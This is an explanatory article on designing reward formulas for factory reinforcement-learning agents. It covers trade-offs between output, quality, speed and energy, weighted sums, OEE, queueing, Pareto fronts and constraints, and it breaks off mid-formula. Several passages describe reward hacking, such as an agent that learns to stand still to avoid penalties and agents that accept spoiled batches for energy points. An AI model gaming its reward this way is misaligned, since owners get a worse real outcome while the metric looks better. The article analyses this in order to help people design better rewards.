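# Reward metrics for reinforcement-learning agents in factories: trading off output, quality, speed and cost, and how the metrics are gamed

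## What is a factory agent rewarded for, and why do the goals conflict?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that scored higher. It learns only from these scores, whereas much of machine learning uses examples labelled with the right answers. Engineers have tried the method on games and robots, and increasingly in factories, where a program might set the temperature of a reactor, the speed of a press, or the order in which jobs reach a machine.

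Research on reinforcement learning in factories is fairly new. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Smart Manufacturing*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 264 papers on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Their search started with 2013 and found no such papers from 2013 to 2015, but 101 from 2021. About 79% of the papers dealt with manufacturing itself rather than product design, distribution or maintenance.

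A factory owner typically wants high output, few defects, prompt delivery, and low energy and material bills, but the agent receives a single number as its score. Whoever writes the formula for that score has to combine these goals, which is hard because, past a certain point, a setting that improves one usually makes another worse.

### State, action, policy, reward and return

An invented machine will do for the vocabulary, and for the arithmetic further on. It makes one kind of part, and the only thing anyone can adjust is its speed, which has four settings: 60, 80, 100 or 120 parts an hour. (Every figure for this machine is made up.)

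The *agent* is the learned controller that picks the speed. At the start of each hour it takes in the *state*, which is the information it has about the machine at that moment, such as the current speed and the number of defective parts in the last hour. It then picks an *action*, here one of the four speeds. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. It can be a simple lookup table ("after an hour with more than five defects, run at 80") or a neural network that takes in hundreds of sensor readings and outputs a probability for each action.

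At the end of the hour the plant's software works out the *reward*, a single number, and passes it to the agent. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The reward formula is not part of the agent, so the agent can affect the reward only through what it does to the machine and to the readings that go into the formula.

Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over time. Usually the later rewards count for less:

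$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the coming hour, $r_2$ is the reward for the hour after that, and $\gamma$ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the coming hour counts in full, the next at 90% and the one after at 81%. Li and colleagues justify the discount on the grounds that the same action will not reliably bring the same reward in future. The discount also has a mathematical purpose, because without it a machine that runs with no fixed end could accumulate an infinite total reward, and there is no way to rank two policies that both score infinity.

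Maximizing the return is simple for the invented machine, because one hour's speed has no effect on the next hour. The best policy is to always run at the speed with the highest hourly reward, which can be found from a table with four rows. Real equipment heats up and wears. An hour at full speed can bring a high reward but leave a blunt tool that costs more than the hour earned, and an agent trained only on the next reward would never learn to avoid this.

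### Agents that set machines and agents that schedule orders

Factory agents do two different jobs, process control and production scheduling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (2025) treats them separately, alongside other uses such as inventory management and maintenance planning.

A process-control agent chooses settings such as speed, temperature, pressure or flow. In a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical, the state might consist of readings from thermometers and other sensors. The actions might be targets for temperature and stirring rate, which ordinary feedback controllers then reach by adjusting the heaters and motors. The reward might be the rate at which the chemical forms. The agent on the invented machine is also a process-control agent, but it chooses only one setting.

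A scheduling agent decides which order goes where and when, but does not change the settings. Pálvölgyi, Viharos and colleagues (2026), in *Production Cell Operation Optimization by Reinforcement Learning*, built one with engineers from Opel's plant at Szentgotthárd in Hungary. Their production cell has two handling units that carry products between several machining stations, with occasional cleaning. The agent ran in a simulation of the cell. It received 45 values, including the position of each handling unit, the product it carried and the time at which each station would finish. It chose among 21 actions, which all involved moving, picking up or putting down a product, or waiting.

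Goals conflict in both jobs. On a machine, the conflict is often physical, because running it faster produces more defective parts. In a schedule, the conflict is over which order to run next. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) describes a coating line that loses time when it switches products. How much time it loses depends on which product follows which. Always picking the order with the smallest changeover saves setup time but leaves urgent orders waiting, while always picking the order with the earliest due date does the reverse.

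In the coating study, the trained agent balanced the measures without any of them getting significantly worse, on a modelled line with breakdowns and random disturbances. This is encouraging, but the agent was compared with simple dispatching rules (fixed rules such as "earliest due date first"), no human planner took part, and the results were sensitive to the training settings.

### What the owner wants and what the formula contains

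The *intended objective* is what the owner wants from a machine or a schedule. It may include things that nobody measures, such as whether customers come back. A reward formula can only contain quantities that the plant can measure soon enough to use in training. A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that stands in for the intended objective.

The Opel cell shows that a proxy can be necessary even when the goal is clear. Pálvölgyi and colleagues wanted to maximize finished products per hour. But finishing a product takes a long series of correct moves, which an agent rarely completes early in training, so a reward for finished products alone would nearly always be zero. Their formula had five parts: a large reward for each finished product, smaller rewards for keeping the machining stations in use and for each successful exchange of a product at a station, and penalties for wasteful movement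 and for deadlock. They found the weights by trying many combinations. With some of these, the agent learned to stand still because that avoided the penalties.

The team also used the proxy to compare four learning algorithms. Three of the four failed to finish a single product within the allotted number of steps, so the team could not compare the algorithms by products per hour and used total reward instead.

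How well did total reward track the real goal? Perhaps not very well. In later runs the team narrowed the agent's choices at each moment. One setup allowed only what the plant's existing rules would do; another allowed the rules' choice plus two further feasible moves. The looser setup earned the higher average reward, 59 against 41.5, if the paper's table lists the setups in the same order as its text. Yet the looser setup reached only 82% of the throughput of the plant's purely rule-based method. On that reading the reward and the output ranked the two methods in opposite orders. It is a single case and the reading could be wrong, but it is the sort of gap that matters here. (When an agent raises the proxy in a way that makes the intended objective worse, researchers call it *reward hacking*.)

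### How plants measure the four goals

**Quantity** is the number of parts or tonnes a plant makes in a given period. A counter at the machine's exit gives the total. The owner usually cares about the number of *good* parts, and counting those also requires inspection.

**Quality** is how much of the output meets its specification. For separate parts, the usual measure is the *scrap rate*, the share of parts started that turn out defective. A chemical plant has no parts to count, so the measure is *off-spec product*, the tonnes that fail a requirement such as purity or viscosity. The measurements come from cameras, gauges or a laboratory, and laboratory results may take hours.

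**Speed** can mean throughput or lead time, which are easy to confuse. *Throughput* is the production rate, in parts or tonnes per unit of time. Over a shift of fixed length, it ranks policies exactly as quantity does. *Lead time* is the time an order spends in the factory from release to completion, and it is the speed a customer notices. A plant with high throughput can still have a very long lead time.

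A plant can measure lead time by stamping each order with its start and finish. It can also work it out from counts. Little and Graves, in *Little's Law*, describe the relation that makes this possible:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Little's law is $L = \lambda W$, where $L$ is the average number of items in a system, $\lambda$ is their average arrival rate, and $W$ is the average time each one spends there. In the terms used by *Maintenance Mindset*, a Plant Services column for factory engineers, work in progress equals exit rate times lead time. A factory with an average of 100 open orders that finishes 20 a day therefore has an average lead time of five days, which it can calculate without timing individual orders. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* adds that the relation is numerically exact over a finite period, such as the one a plant's records cover. The simplest case is a shop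 that is empty when it opens and when it closes. Factories rarely empty out overnight, so orders still under way at the start or end of the period must be counted carefully.

**Resource cost** covers energy, material and consumables. Electricity meters measure the kilowatt-hours used, and storeroom records show how much material went into each part started. Energy per good part is normally a fairer measure than energy per hour, which falls if the machine makes less.

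### The invented machine in numbers

The invented machine scraps 1% of its parts at 60 parts an hour and 25% at 120. Its energy use rises faster than its speed. A good part sells for 5 euros. Material costs 3.50 euros for every part started, including scrapped parts, and electricity costs 0.20 euros per kilowatt-hour.

| Speed (parts started per hour) | Scrap rate | Good parts per hour | Energy (kWh per hour) | Energy per good part (kWh) | Profit (euros per hour) |
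|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | 59.4 | 38 | 0.64 | 79.4 |
| 80 | 2% | 78.4 | 52 | 0.66 | 101.6 |
| 100 | 8% | 92.0 | 70 | 0.76 | 96.0 |
| 120 | 25% | 90.0 | 92 | 1.02 | 11.6 |

For example, at a speed of 80, the 78.4 good parts bring in 392 euros. Material for 80 parts costs 280 euros and electricity costs 10.40 euros, which leaves 101.60 euros.

Each column could serve as the reward. An agent that receives one point per part started will settle on 120. If it receives one point per *good* part, it will settle on 100, and if it is rewarded for profit, it will settle on 80. An agent rewarded for a low scrap rate or low energy per good part will settle on 60. The learning works equally well in every case, and the speeds differ only because the reward formulas do.

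If the owner wants profit, some of these proxies are worse than others. Compared with running at the most profitable speed, the agent rewarded for good parts costs the owner 5.60 euros an hour, the agent rewarded for minimising scrap costs 22.20, and the agent rewarded for all parts costs 90. Counting good parts is therefore a tolerable substitute for profit on this machine, but including defective parts in the count makes the loss close to ruinous.

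Profit falls between 80 and 100, even though the machine makes more good parts at 100. Of the extra 20 parts started, only 13.6 come out good, so 32% of the additional parts are scrap, although the average scrap rate at that speed is only 8%. With a selling price of 5 euros and material at 3.50, a part covers the cost of its material only if the chance of scrap is below 30%. The extra parts therefore lose a little money, even before electricity is counted. A monthly chart of the average scrap rate would not show this loss.

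The prices act as weights here, since they set how much scrap or electricity one more good part is worth. The profit column also rests on the assumptions that the plant can sell every good part, that inspection catches every bad one, and that running fast does no lasting damage. If any of these is false in a real plant, hourly profit is itself a proxy.

### Overall equipment effectiveness

Many factories already combine several of these measures in one figure, and it would be a natural candidate for a reward. *Overall equipment effectiveness*, or OEE, goes back to the Japanese maintenance expert Seiichi Nakajima. Stefana, Cocca and colleagues (2022), in *Resource Overall Equipment Cost Loss indicator to assess equipment performance*, set out his definition, which is the product of three rates:

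$$\text{OEE} = \text{availability} \times \text{performance} \times \text{quality}$$

- Availability is operating time divided by loading time. Loading time is the time for which the plant planned to produce, with planned stops already taken out. Operating time is what remains after breakdowns, set-ups and adjustments.
- Performance is the ideal cycle time (the shortest possible time for one part) times the number of parts processed, divided by operating time.
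- Quality is the number of parts without defects divided by the number processed. Parts that need rework count as defective.

The invented machine never stops, so its availability is 100%. Its ideal rate is 120 parts an hour, or one part every 30 seconds.

| Speed | Availability | Performance | Quality | OEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 50.0% | 99% | 49.5% |
| 80 | 100% | 66.7% | 98% | 65.3% |
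| 100 | 100% | 83.3% | 92% | 76.7% |
| 120 | 100% | 100.0% | 75% | 75.0% |

OEE peaks at 100, which is also where the number of good parts peaks. This is no coincidence. Multiply the three rates together and most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$\text{OEE} = \frac{\text{ideal cycle time} \times \text{good parts}}{\text{loading time}}$$

For one machine with a fixed product and fixed planned hours, OEE is therefore the count of good parts multiplied by a constant, and an agent trained on it would behave exactly like an agent trained on the count itself. An engineer can use the three separate rates to find where the losses are, but can't tell this from their product alone.

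OEE does not peak at the most profitable speed because its formula counts a scrapped part as 30 lost seconds and leaves out electricity and the 3.50 euros of material in the part. At a speed of 120, the machine's OEE is 75%, close to its peak, but the machine earns 11.60 euros an hour.

Stefana and colleagues make the same criticism about real equipment. A machine can start to draw more power without any change in its production times, so a measure based on time will not change. They also note that the three rates carry equal weight, so two machines with identical rates can be losing quite different amounts of money. They therefore state every loss in money, with a separate term for excess use of material, consumables and energy. On the three-spindle machine they studied, the most critical production orders cost about 60% more than the minimum possible under the most efficient conditions.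 That figure includes lost time and defects as well as wasted resources, so it does not isolate what OEE leaves out, but it gives an idea of how much inefficiency can cost on one machine.

OEE also omits lead time. Set-ups reduce availability, so a plant can raise its OEE by changing products less often and running longer batches while orders for other products wait.

### Why more output means longer lead times

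Loading a machine more heavily to raise output makes lead times longer, and they increase very quickly near full capacity. If the extra output comes from a quicker machine instead, lead times generally get shorter.

The simplest model of a queue gives the size of the effect. Orders arrive at random at a single workstation, wait their turn, and leave when the workstation has finished them. Write $\mu$ for the capacity, the average number of orders that the workstation could finish in an hour if it were never idle, and $\lambda$ for the average number that arrive. The average time an order spends in the system, waiting included, is

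$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Let the capacity be 10 orders an hour, which means that an average order needs six minutes of actual work. With 8 arrivals an hour, $W$ is $1/(10-8)$ of an hour, or 30 minutes, of which 24 are waiting. With 9 arrivals it is $1/(10-9)$, a full hour, of which 54 minutes are waiting. Output has gone up by an eighth and lead time has doubled. At 9.5 arrivals an order takes two hours, and at 9.9 it takes ten. (Little's Law gives the crowding on the shop floor: 4 orders present on average at 8 arrivals an hour, and 9 orders at 9.)

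The time an order takes to get through depends on the spare capacity, $\mu - \lambda$, which clears the queue after a busy spell even though it looks like waste on a utilisation chart. A workstation's idle time at ten o'clock cannot be saved for eleven o'clock, when three orders arrive together. Going from 8 to 9 arrivals halves the spare capacity, so it doubles the time. An agent rewarded only for throughput would release every order it could, and its reward would not reflect the hours those orders then spent waiting.

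The formula holds only under some strict assumptions:

- Orders arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate (a Poisson process).
- Processing times are independent too, and follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few very long ones.
- There is one workstation, it handles one order at a time, it never breaks down, and there is unlimited room for orders to wait.
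- Arrivals stay below capacity, and the system has run for long enough to settle into its averages. At 10 arrivals an hour or more the queue never settles.

Hardly any factory meets all of these conditions. Processing times on a real machine tend to vary less than the exponential distribution implies, and planners schedule the release of orders instead of leaving it to chance. Both shorten the queue. If identical jobs arrived at perfectly even intervals, no queue would form below capacity and every order would take six minutes. Breakdowns and changeovers, however, lengthen the queue. The figures of 30 and 60 minutes therefore describe the model, not any actual plant, but the steep climb near full capacity appears wherever arrivals or processing times vary at random.

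If the scheduler ignores how long each job will take, the average lead time is the same whether the workstation takes orders first come, first served or at random. A scheduler that knows the job lengths can lower the average by taking the shortest jobs first, but the long jobs then wait longer. A scheduling agent rewarded for average lead time is likely to learn to do this, which makes the customers who placed the largest orders wait longer.

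## How are output, quality and cost combined into one reward?

The simplest way to combine several measures into one reward is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each measure by a fixed number, called its weight, and adds the results. Measures the owner wants to keep low, such as scrap, have negative weights.

### Weights as prices

Profit on the invented machine is already a weighted sum. A good part brings in 1.50 euros after material, a scrapped part loses 3.50 euros, and each kilowatt-hour costs 0.20 euros:

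$$\text{profit} = 1.5 \times \text{good parts} - 3.5 \times \text{scrapped parts} - 0.2 \times \text{kWh}$$

The weights set the rates of exchange between good parts, scrap and energy. Here one scrapped part cancels the gain from about 2.3 good parts, and the gain from one good part offsets the penalty for using 7.5 kWh. A well-trained agent will make any trade that increases its reward at these rates. Only the ratios between the weights affect its choice, so doubling all three doubles every reward but leaves the ranking of the speeds unchanged.

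The weights in a reward act as prices, even if the engineer who sets them doesn't think of them that way. Suppose she adds one point for each good part and subtracts one for each scrapped part, because that looks neutral. The four speeds then score 58.8, 76.8, 84.0 and 60.0, and the agent settles on 100. Her formula treats a scrapped part as no worse than a missed sale, and electricity as free. With the real prices, the agent settles on 80.

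In this example, changing the scrap weight affects the agent's behaviour only when the weight crosses a threshold. If the weights for good parts and electricity stay at 1.5 and 0.2 and the scrap weight is $w$, speed 80 earns $107.2 - 1.6w$ and speed 100 earns $124 - 8w$. These are equal at $w = 2.625$. The agent runs at 100 below that value and at 80 above it, until $w$ reaches about 25.7 and it switches to 60. Scrap weights of 3 and 20 therefore produce the same behaviour, but raising the weight from 2.6 to 2.7 cuts the speed from 100 to 80. Someone tuning the weight by trial and error would see no change over a wide range and then a sudden jump.

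A plant can look up the prices of material and electricity, but its owner has to estimate a price for late orders and lost customers, or leave them out of the weighted sum and set limits on them instead. A weighted sum also applies the same price to every unit, so the hundredth hour of delay lowers the reward by the same amount as the first, even though it often costs the plant more.

### Units and scaling

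A weight is a price per unit, so it is correct only for that unit. Suppose each part from the invented machine weighs half a kilogram, and the plant switches from counting scrap by hand to weighing it. Scrap now enters the formula in kilograms. If nobody edits the formula, it charges 3.50 euros per kilogram, which is 1.75 euros per part. That is below 2.625, so an agent that is still learning will move from 80 to 100. Profit falls by 5.60 euros an hour, but the reward rises from 101.60 to 110, and the training chart would show an improvement.

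Engineers often rescale the measures before adding them, partly because a neural network learns poorly when one term is thousands of times larger than the rest. A common method is min–max normalisation, which subtracts a measure's lowest value and divides by its range, so that every measure runs from 0 to 1. Even with equal weights, the ranges then set the relative prices of the measures. On the invented machine, good parts range from 59.4 to 92 an hour, scrap from 0.6 to 30, and energy from 38 to 92 kWh. If a good part is worth 1.50 euros, equal weights on the rescaled measures price a scrapped part at 1.66 euros and a kilowatt-hour at 0.91 euros, more than four times the real tariff.

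In this case the agent still chooses speed 80. Removing the 120 setting, which no profitable policy would use, narrows the scrap range to between 0.6 and 8 and raises the implied price of a scrapped part to 6.61 euros, although nothing about the material has changed. Speed 80 still scores highest, but it is now almost level with 60. Writing the formula in money first and then dividing the whole reward by one constant is safer, because this gives the network smaller numbers without changing the ratios between its terms.

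### The Pareto front and its dents

Some settings are bad choices whatever the prices. *MO-Playground* (2026), a robotics toolkit for training agents with several goals, uses the standard test, in which one policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. On the invented machine, speed 100 dominates 120 because it makes more good parts (92 against 90) with less scrap and less electricity. No speed dominates 60, 80 or 100, because each step up from 60 to 100 produces more good parts but also more scrap, and uses more electricity.

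The outcomes that no other outcome dominates form the *Pareto front*. Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights on the owner's goals always gives a point on the front, but the front can contain points that no choice of weights will give.

Take an invented reactor that makes two products and can run in three ways. In a day it can make 10 tonnes of product A and no B, or 4 tonnes of each, or 10 tonnes of B and no A. Written as pairs, the outcomes are (10,0), (4,4) and (0,10), and none of them dominates another. Give product A a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and product B the weight $1-w$. The scores are

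$$10w, \qquad 4, \qquad 10(1-w)$$

At $w = 0.5$ the three outcomes score 5, 4 and 5. Any other value of $w$ raises one of the extremes above 5, while (4,4) still scores 4. So the agent will always specialise in one product, whatever the weights. On a graph, (4,4) lies below the straight line that joins the two extremes.

The same thing happens in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or a more valuable one further away. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that, on the original map, one of just two policies is best for any weighting of treasure against time. The experiments therefore used a redrawn map, on which each treasure is the best choice for about 10% of the weightings.

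A plant can sometimes manage without the middle outcome, (4,4). If the reactor makes only A one day and only B the next, it averages 5 tonnes of each per day, which is better than 4. This works if the plant has a warehouse and its customers care about monthly totals. If product B spoils overnight, or a customer needs both products every morning, only (4,4) is acceptable, and no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. Averaging often doesn't help with quality either, because a batch far above specification doesn't make up for one that fails.

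### Switching idle machines off

A trade-off curve from a simulated car-parts line suggests that real production lines might have such dents. The curve comes from work at Politecnico di Milano, partly with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, on agents that switch off idle machines. A machine waiting for a part still draws power. Switching it off saves energy, but the machine takes time to restart, and parts may queue in the meantime.

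Loffredo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient Control of Production Systems*, began with one workstation on a line that makes cylinder heads. It has six identical machines, each of which draws 15 kW when busy and 9.3 kW when idle. A part arrives every 20 seconds on average and takes about 84 seconds to process. On those figures about four machines are busy at any time, and idling uses roughly a fifth of the electricity. The agent decides how many of the six to keep on. Its reward is

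$$R = \varphi\, e^{\,T/T_{\max}-1} + (1-\varphi)\, e^{-zE}$$

Here $T$ is the throughput since the start of the run, $T_{\max}$ is the throughput with every machine always on, and $E$ is the energy used since the last reward. The weight $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the agent is rewarded only for output and leaves every machine on, and at 0 it switches them all off.

Loffredo set the scaling constant $z$ to one ten-thousandth because $E$ is in kilojoules and, when it isn't zero, usually lies between 100 and 10,000. The energy term therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.37 over that range, and the output term has a similar spread. If the meter had reported kilowatt-hours and $z$ had stayed the same, the largest reading would have been 2.8 and the energy term would never have dropped below 0.999, so the agent would have had almost no reason to switch anything off.

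With $\varphi$ at 0.97, the agent saved 7.72% of the workstation's energy and lost 1.20% of its throughput. A simple rule that switches a machine off as soon as it finishes a part, and on again when the next part arrives, did worse on both measures, saving 5.72% and losing 3.34%. The agent did not reach the optimum, which Loffredo could calculate exactly for this one workstation. The optimal solution saved 8.86% with throughput losses capped at 1.15%.

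Loffredo then gave a single agent control of 12 of the line's 20 stages, leaving out the stages where people work, and repeated the training with several reward weights. Each result is an average over ten simulated 30-day runs, compared with leaving every machine on.

| Weight on output ($\varphi$) | Throughput lost | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.70% | 2.91% |
| 0.98 | 0.85% | 5.79% |
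| 0.97 | 1.27% | 6.51% |
| 0.96 | 3.52% | 8.89% |
| 0.95 | 4.08% | 9.02% |

The row for 0.99 appears to lie in a dent. A plant could run the 0.98 agent 82% of the time and leave everything on for the rest. It would lose 0.70% of its throughput, the same as with the 0.99 agent, but save about 4.8% of its energy instead of 2.91%. The exact gap is uncertain because the throughput losses have margins of error of about 0.1 percentage points.

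Loffredo judged 0.98 to be the best weight, but whether it is depends on prices, which the percentages don't include. Over a year, the line would make 4,472 fewer parts with this agent and save about 690 gigajoules, or about 43 kWh for each lost part. At the invented machine's tariff of 0.20 euros per kWh, that is less than 9 euros. If the plant could have sold those cylinder heads at a margin above 9 euros each, the agent loses it money. Loffredo's alternative is to make the missing parts in overtime, which still leaves an energy saving of 5.11%, but that figure doesn't account for overtime wages.

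It would be hard to infer any of this from $\varphi$ itself, because the exponentials make both terms nonlinear, and the output term is an average over the whole run while the energy term covers only the latest interval. On the single workstation, raising $\varphi$ from 0.97 to 0.98 cut the energy saving from 7.72% to 2.72%, whereas the results at 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 were similar. The same weight also has different effects on different machines. Loffredo tried 0.97 on 33 simulated workstations with different buffers, power draws and workloads, and throughput losses ranged from 0.68% to 3.52%.

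Even on one line, the same weight can have different effects depending on whether one agent or several control the line. *Reinforcement learning for energy-efficient control of multi-stage production lines* (Loffredo, May and Matta, 2023) put a separate agent on each of the 12 stages. Each agent observed only its own stage and was rewarded only for that stage. The best weight was 0.99, which saved 4.91% of the energy and reduced throughput by 2.11%. The energy saving fell to 3.11% if the plant made up the lost parts in overtime. Loffredo's thesis reports the results for other weights. At 0.97, the twelve agents reduced throughput by 8.87%, seven times as much as the single agent did with the same weight.

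The thesis concludes that one agent with a view of the whole line is better than twelve with a view of one stage each. That is plausible, but the comparison also changes the learning algorithm. When Loffredo trained a single agent with the algorithm that the twelve had used, it lost 2.11% of throughput and saved only 3.53% of the energy, which is worse than the twelve managed. (The same table lists identical savings for a different algorithm, so this figure may be a slip.)

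The calculations above are possible only because Loffredo published results for more than the chosen weight. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling in Manufacturing Industry* (Bahana and Raharya, 2026) reports just one weighting, for a simulation of three robots that take jobs from a circular conveyor. The reward gives a weight of 5 to completed operations, 2 to a term that combines a robot's relative speed with its energy use, and 0.5 to waiting for a suitable job. Over 1,000 test runs, the robots used 250 units of energy on average, 40.62% less than the 421 units used under a first-come-first-processed rule. They also finished slightly sooner on average, in 237 steps against 241.

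This is a good result, at least in simulation, but a manager with an urgent order can't use it to work out how much energy it would take to finish ten steps earlier. *Graph-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Unrelated Parallel Machine Scheduling* (2026) plots setup time against tardiness, but only to compare scheduling methods, not to show what happens as the weights change.

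### One agent for many weightings

Each row of Loffredo's table needed its own training run. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* instead aims to produce policies for many weightings of the goals. At each step, the agent receives a separate reward for each goal rather than one combined reward.

An owner who knows the weights before training needs only one policy. But prices often become clear only later, or managers want to see the options before they commit. For these cases, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a *coverage set*, a set of policies that contains a best one for every weighting. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that someone who already has a coverage set can respond very quickly when market prices change.

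For the invented machine, the coverage set contains three policies, which run it at speeds of 60, 80 and 100. At current prices, speed 80 is the most profitable. Speed 100 would become the most profitable if the price of material fell from 3.50 euros to below 3.22, or if the selling price rose from 5 euros to above 5.41. The plant would only need to look up the new best policy, with no retraining.

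Storing a separate policy for every weighting gets clumsy when there are many goals. Newer methods train a single policy that takes the weights as input alongside the sensor readings. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for such methods, calls this preference-conditioned learning. In *AMOR* (2025), which trains simulated characters and robots to move, the training software draws weights at random and gives them to the policy. The policy acts, the simulator returns one reward per goal, and the learning algorithm improves the policy for those weights. After training, an operator can change the behaviour immediately by entering new weights.

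Even with adjustable weights, a method that adds the goals up can't reach the dents in the front. *AMOR* argues that this rarely matters in continuous robot control, where fronts typically have no dents. There is less reason to expect a front without dents in a factory with a few fixed speeds or machines that are either on or off. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), which deals with drones that process computing tasks, warns that once the weights reach an end of the front, pushing them further produces no more extreme results. Likewise, the agent on the invented machine is already at the slowest speed once the scrap weight passes 25.7, so a higher weight can't reduce scrap any further.

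Researchers most often compare sets of policies by their hypervolume, according to *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025), a study of industrial process control. With two goals, the hypervolume is the area that the outcomes dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. For the invented reactor, the hypervolume measured from (0,0) is 16, all of it from the outcome (4,4). A set of policies can therefore lose most of its hypervolume by missing an outcome that no weights would select.

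### Changing weights in metal forming

Manufacturing researchers worked on changing weights well before the recent methods. Dornheim and Link (2018), in *Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning for Reconfigurable Adaptive Optimal Control of Manufacturing Processes*, simulated deep drawing, in which a punch presses a flat metal sheet into a cup while a holder grips the sheet's rim. The agent set the holder's force, between 20 and 140 kilonewtons, at five points during each stroke. It was scored from 0 to 10 at the end of the stroke on each of two conflicting goals, drawing in little material and keeping the thinnest part of the cup thick.

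For every possible action, the agent learned two estimates, one for each goal. It combined them only when it chose an action, so most of what it had learned was still useful after the weights changed. Dornheim and Link tested this with sequences of four tasks, each with new random weights and 1,000 simulated strokes, and repeated the experiment 100 times for each of two learning rules. On the first task the agent did noticeably worse than an ordinary agent trained for a single weighting. From the second task it learned faster than the ordinary agent, but its final results were no better. From the third task, the two performed at about the same level after 750 strokes.

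Dornheim and Link did not combine the scores with a weighted sum, because it tends to prefer extremes and misses dents in the front. They used a weighted harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{w_1/r_1 + w_2/r_2}$$

This combined reward is zero if either $r_1$ or $r_2$ is zero. In the invented reactor example, it is 4 for the middle outcome, (4,4), and 0 for both extremes, so the middle outcome scores highest with any positive weights.

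The harmonic mean can overrate a plan when an agent applies it to expected scores, as this one did. A plan that alternates daily between scores of (10,0) and (0,10) averages (5,5), for which $H$ is 5, but $H$ is 0 on every day. Dornheim and Link acknowledge this mismatch, which a weighted sum avoids because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums. The harmonic mean also depends on where zero is on each scale. Adding 10 to every score in the reactor example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, makes an extreme the best choice under $H$ again, but would not change the best choice under a weighted sum.

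*Reinforcement Learning Agent for Multi-Objective Online Process Parameter Optimization of Manufacturing Processes* (Paranjape, Quader and colleagues, 2025) covers the same kind of process but goes further towards practical use. Its two goals are the radius and thickness of the flange on a pinion, a small gear that a press forms from cold steel. These goals conflict because a wider flange is often thinner. Both concern quality, and the reward does not include output or energy.

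The team checked a detailed simulation of the forming process against trials on a real press, found a deviation below 1%, and then ran 600 simulations. Because the simulation was too slow for training, they fitted two neural networks to its results, one for each dimension. The agent then trained on these networks, choosing the press stroke.

Its learning algorithm was a multi-objective version of maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). One network estimated the future reward for radius and another the future reward for thickness. To improve the policy, the algorithm took a weighted sum of the two estimates and made actions with higher sums more likely, while limiting how far the policy could change in one update. The rewards therefore stayed separate until this step, where the weights set the trade-off between radius and thickness.

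After 50 training episodes, the agent scored 0.864 for radius and 0.866 for thickness, out of a maximum of 1. The team checked whether any small change of settings would improve every goal at once. No such change existed for about 81% of the solutions, across the pinions and a second, open-source factory dataset, and the team counted these as Pareto-optimal. The test is rather lenient. If the agent can change only the stroke, any stroke passes as long as a longer one improves one dimension and a shorter one improves the other. The test also covers only small changes, so it could miss a much better setting further away.

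The second check used the process capability index, which is the width of the permitted range divided by six standard deviations of the product's measurements. It rose from 0.33 to 0.44 for thickness and from 0.32 to 0.38 for radius. If the measurements follow a bell curve centred on the target, the share of pinions with the wrong thickness would fall from about 32% to 19%, and the share with the wrong radius from about 34% to 25%, which is still too high for a working press. Paranjape and Quader, who worked for the company IconPro, also made the agent available through a web interface that responds in about 0.3 seconds, but the agent can't learn while in use.

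The team reports one compromise for the pinions, a radius of 22.3 mm and a thickness of 3.93 mm. An engineer who needed a slightly wider flange would have to rerun the optimisation to find out how much thickness they would lose.

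## When should a goal be a limit instead of a term in the reward?

When the reward is a weighted sum of goals, a well-trained agent will sacrifice any goal whenever it gains more points on the others. Suppose an agent loses 100 points for each off-spec batch, but making one saves energy worth 150 points. The agent will make the batch and come out 50 points ahead. If the owner would never have agreed to that trade, the reward formula is wrong, and more training won't fix it.

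A larger penalty is only a partial fix. At 200 points, the trade no longer raises the reward unless energy prices rise by more than a third. At 1,000 points, the agent stops choosing settings that are certain to spoil a batch, but it may still choose settings that risk spoiling one. If running the reactor cooler saves 150 points a batch and spoils one batch in ten, the average penalty is 100 points a batch. The agent therefore runs the reactor cooler, and a tenth of the product is off-spec.

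Very high penalties can also hinder learning. With some weights, the agent in the Opel cell learned to stand still. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* that penalties add settings, which engineers typically choose by rule of thumb and which affect how good the final policy is.

Even a high penalty in the reward can fail to keep agents within limits. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) simulated a reactor that makes a polymer in batches, and put a high penalty on breaking any of its limits. They trained 288 agents to set the feed rate and water temperatures directly, using three reward formulas and 96 combinations of training settings. Only 58 agents finished all 50 test batches, and only 2 of those broke limits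 in less than 5% of the observed states. The best agent still broke them in 1.54% of states, and was slower than a recipe tuned by hand. The penalty is not the only cause, because much of this is failure to learn: 230 agents did not finish all their batches.

### The price of a limit

An owner who can't name a price for a goal can often name a threshold. The goal then becomes a *constraint*, a limit that the agent must respect and that stays apart from the reward. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the standard form:

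$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

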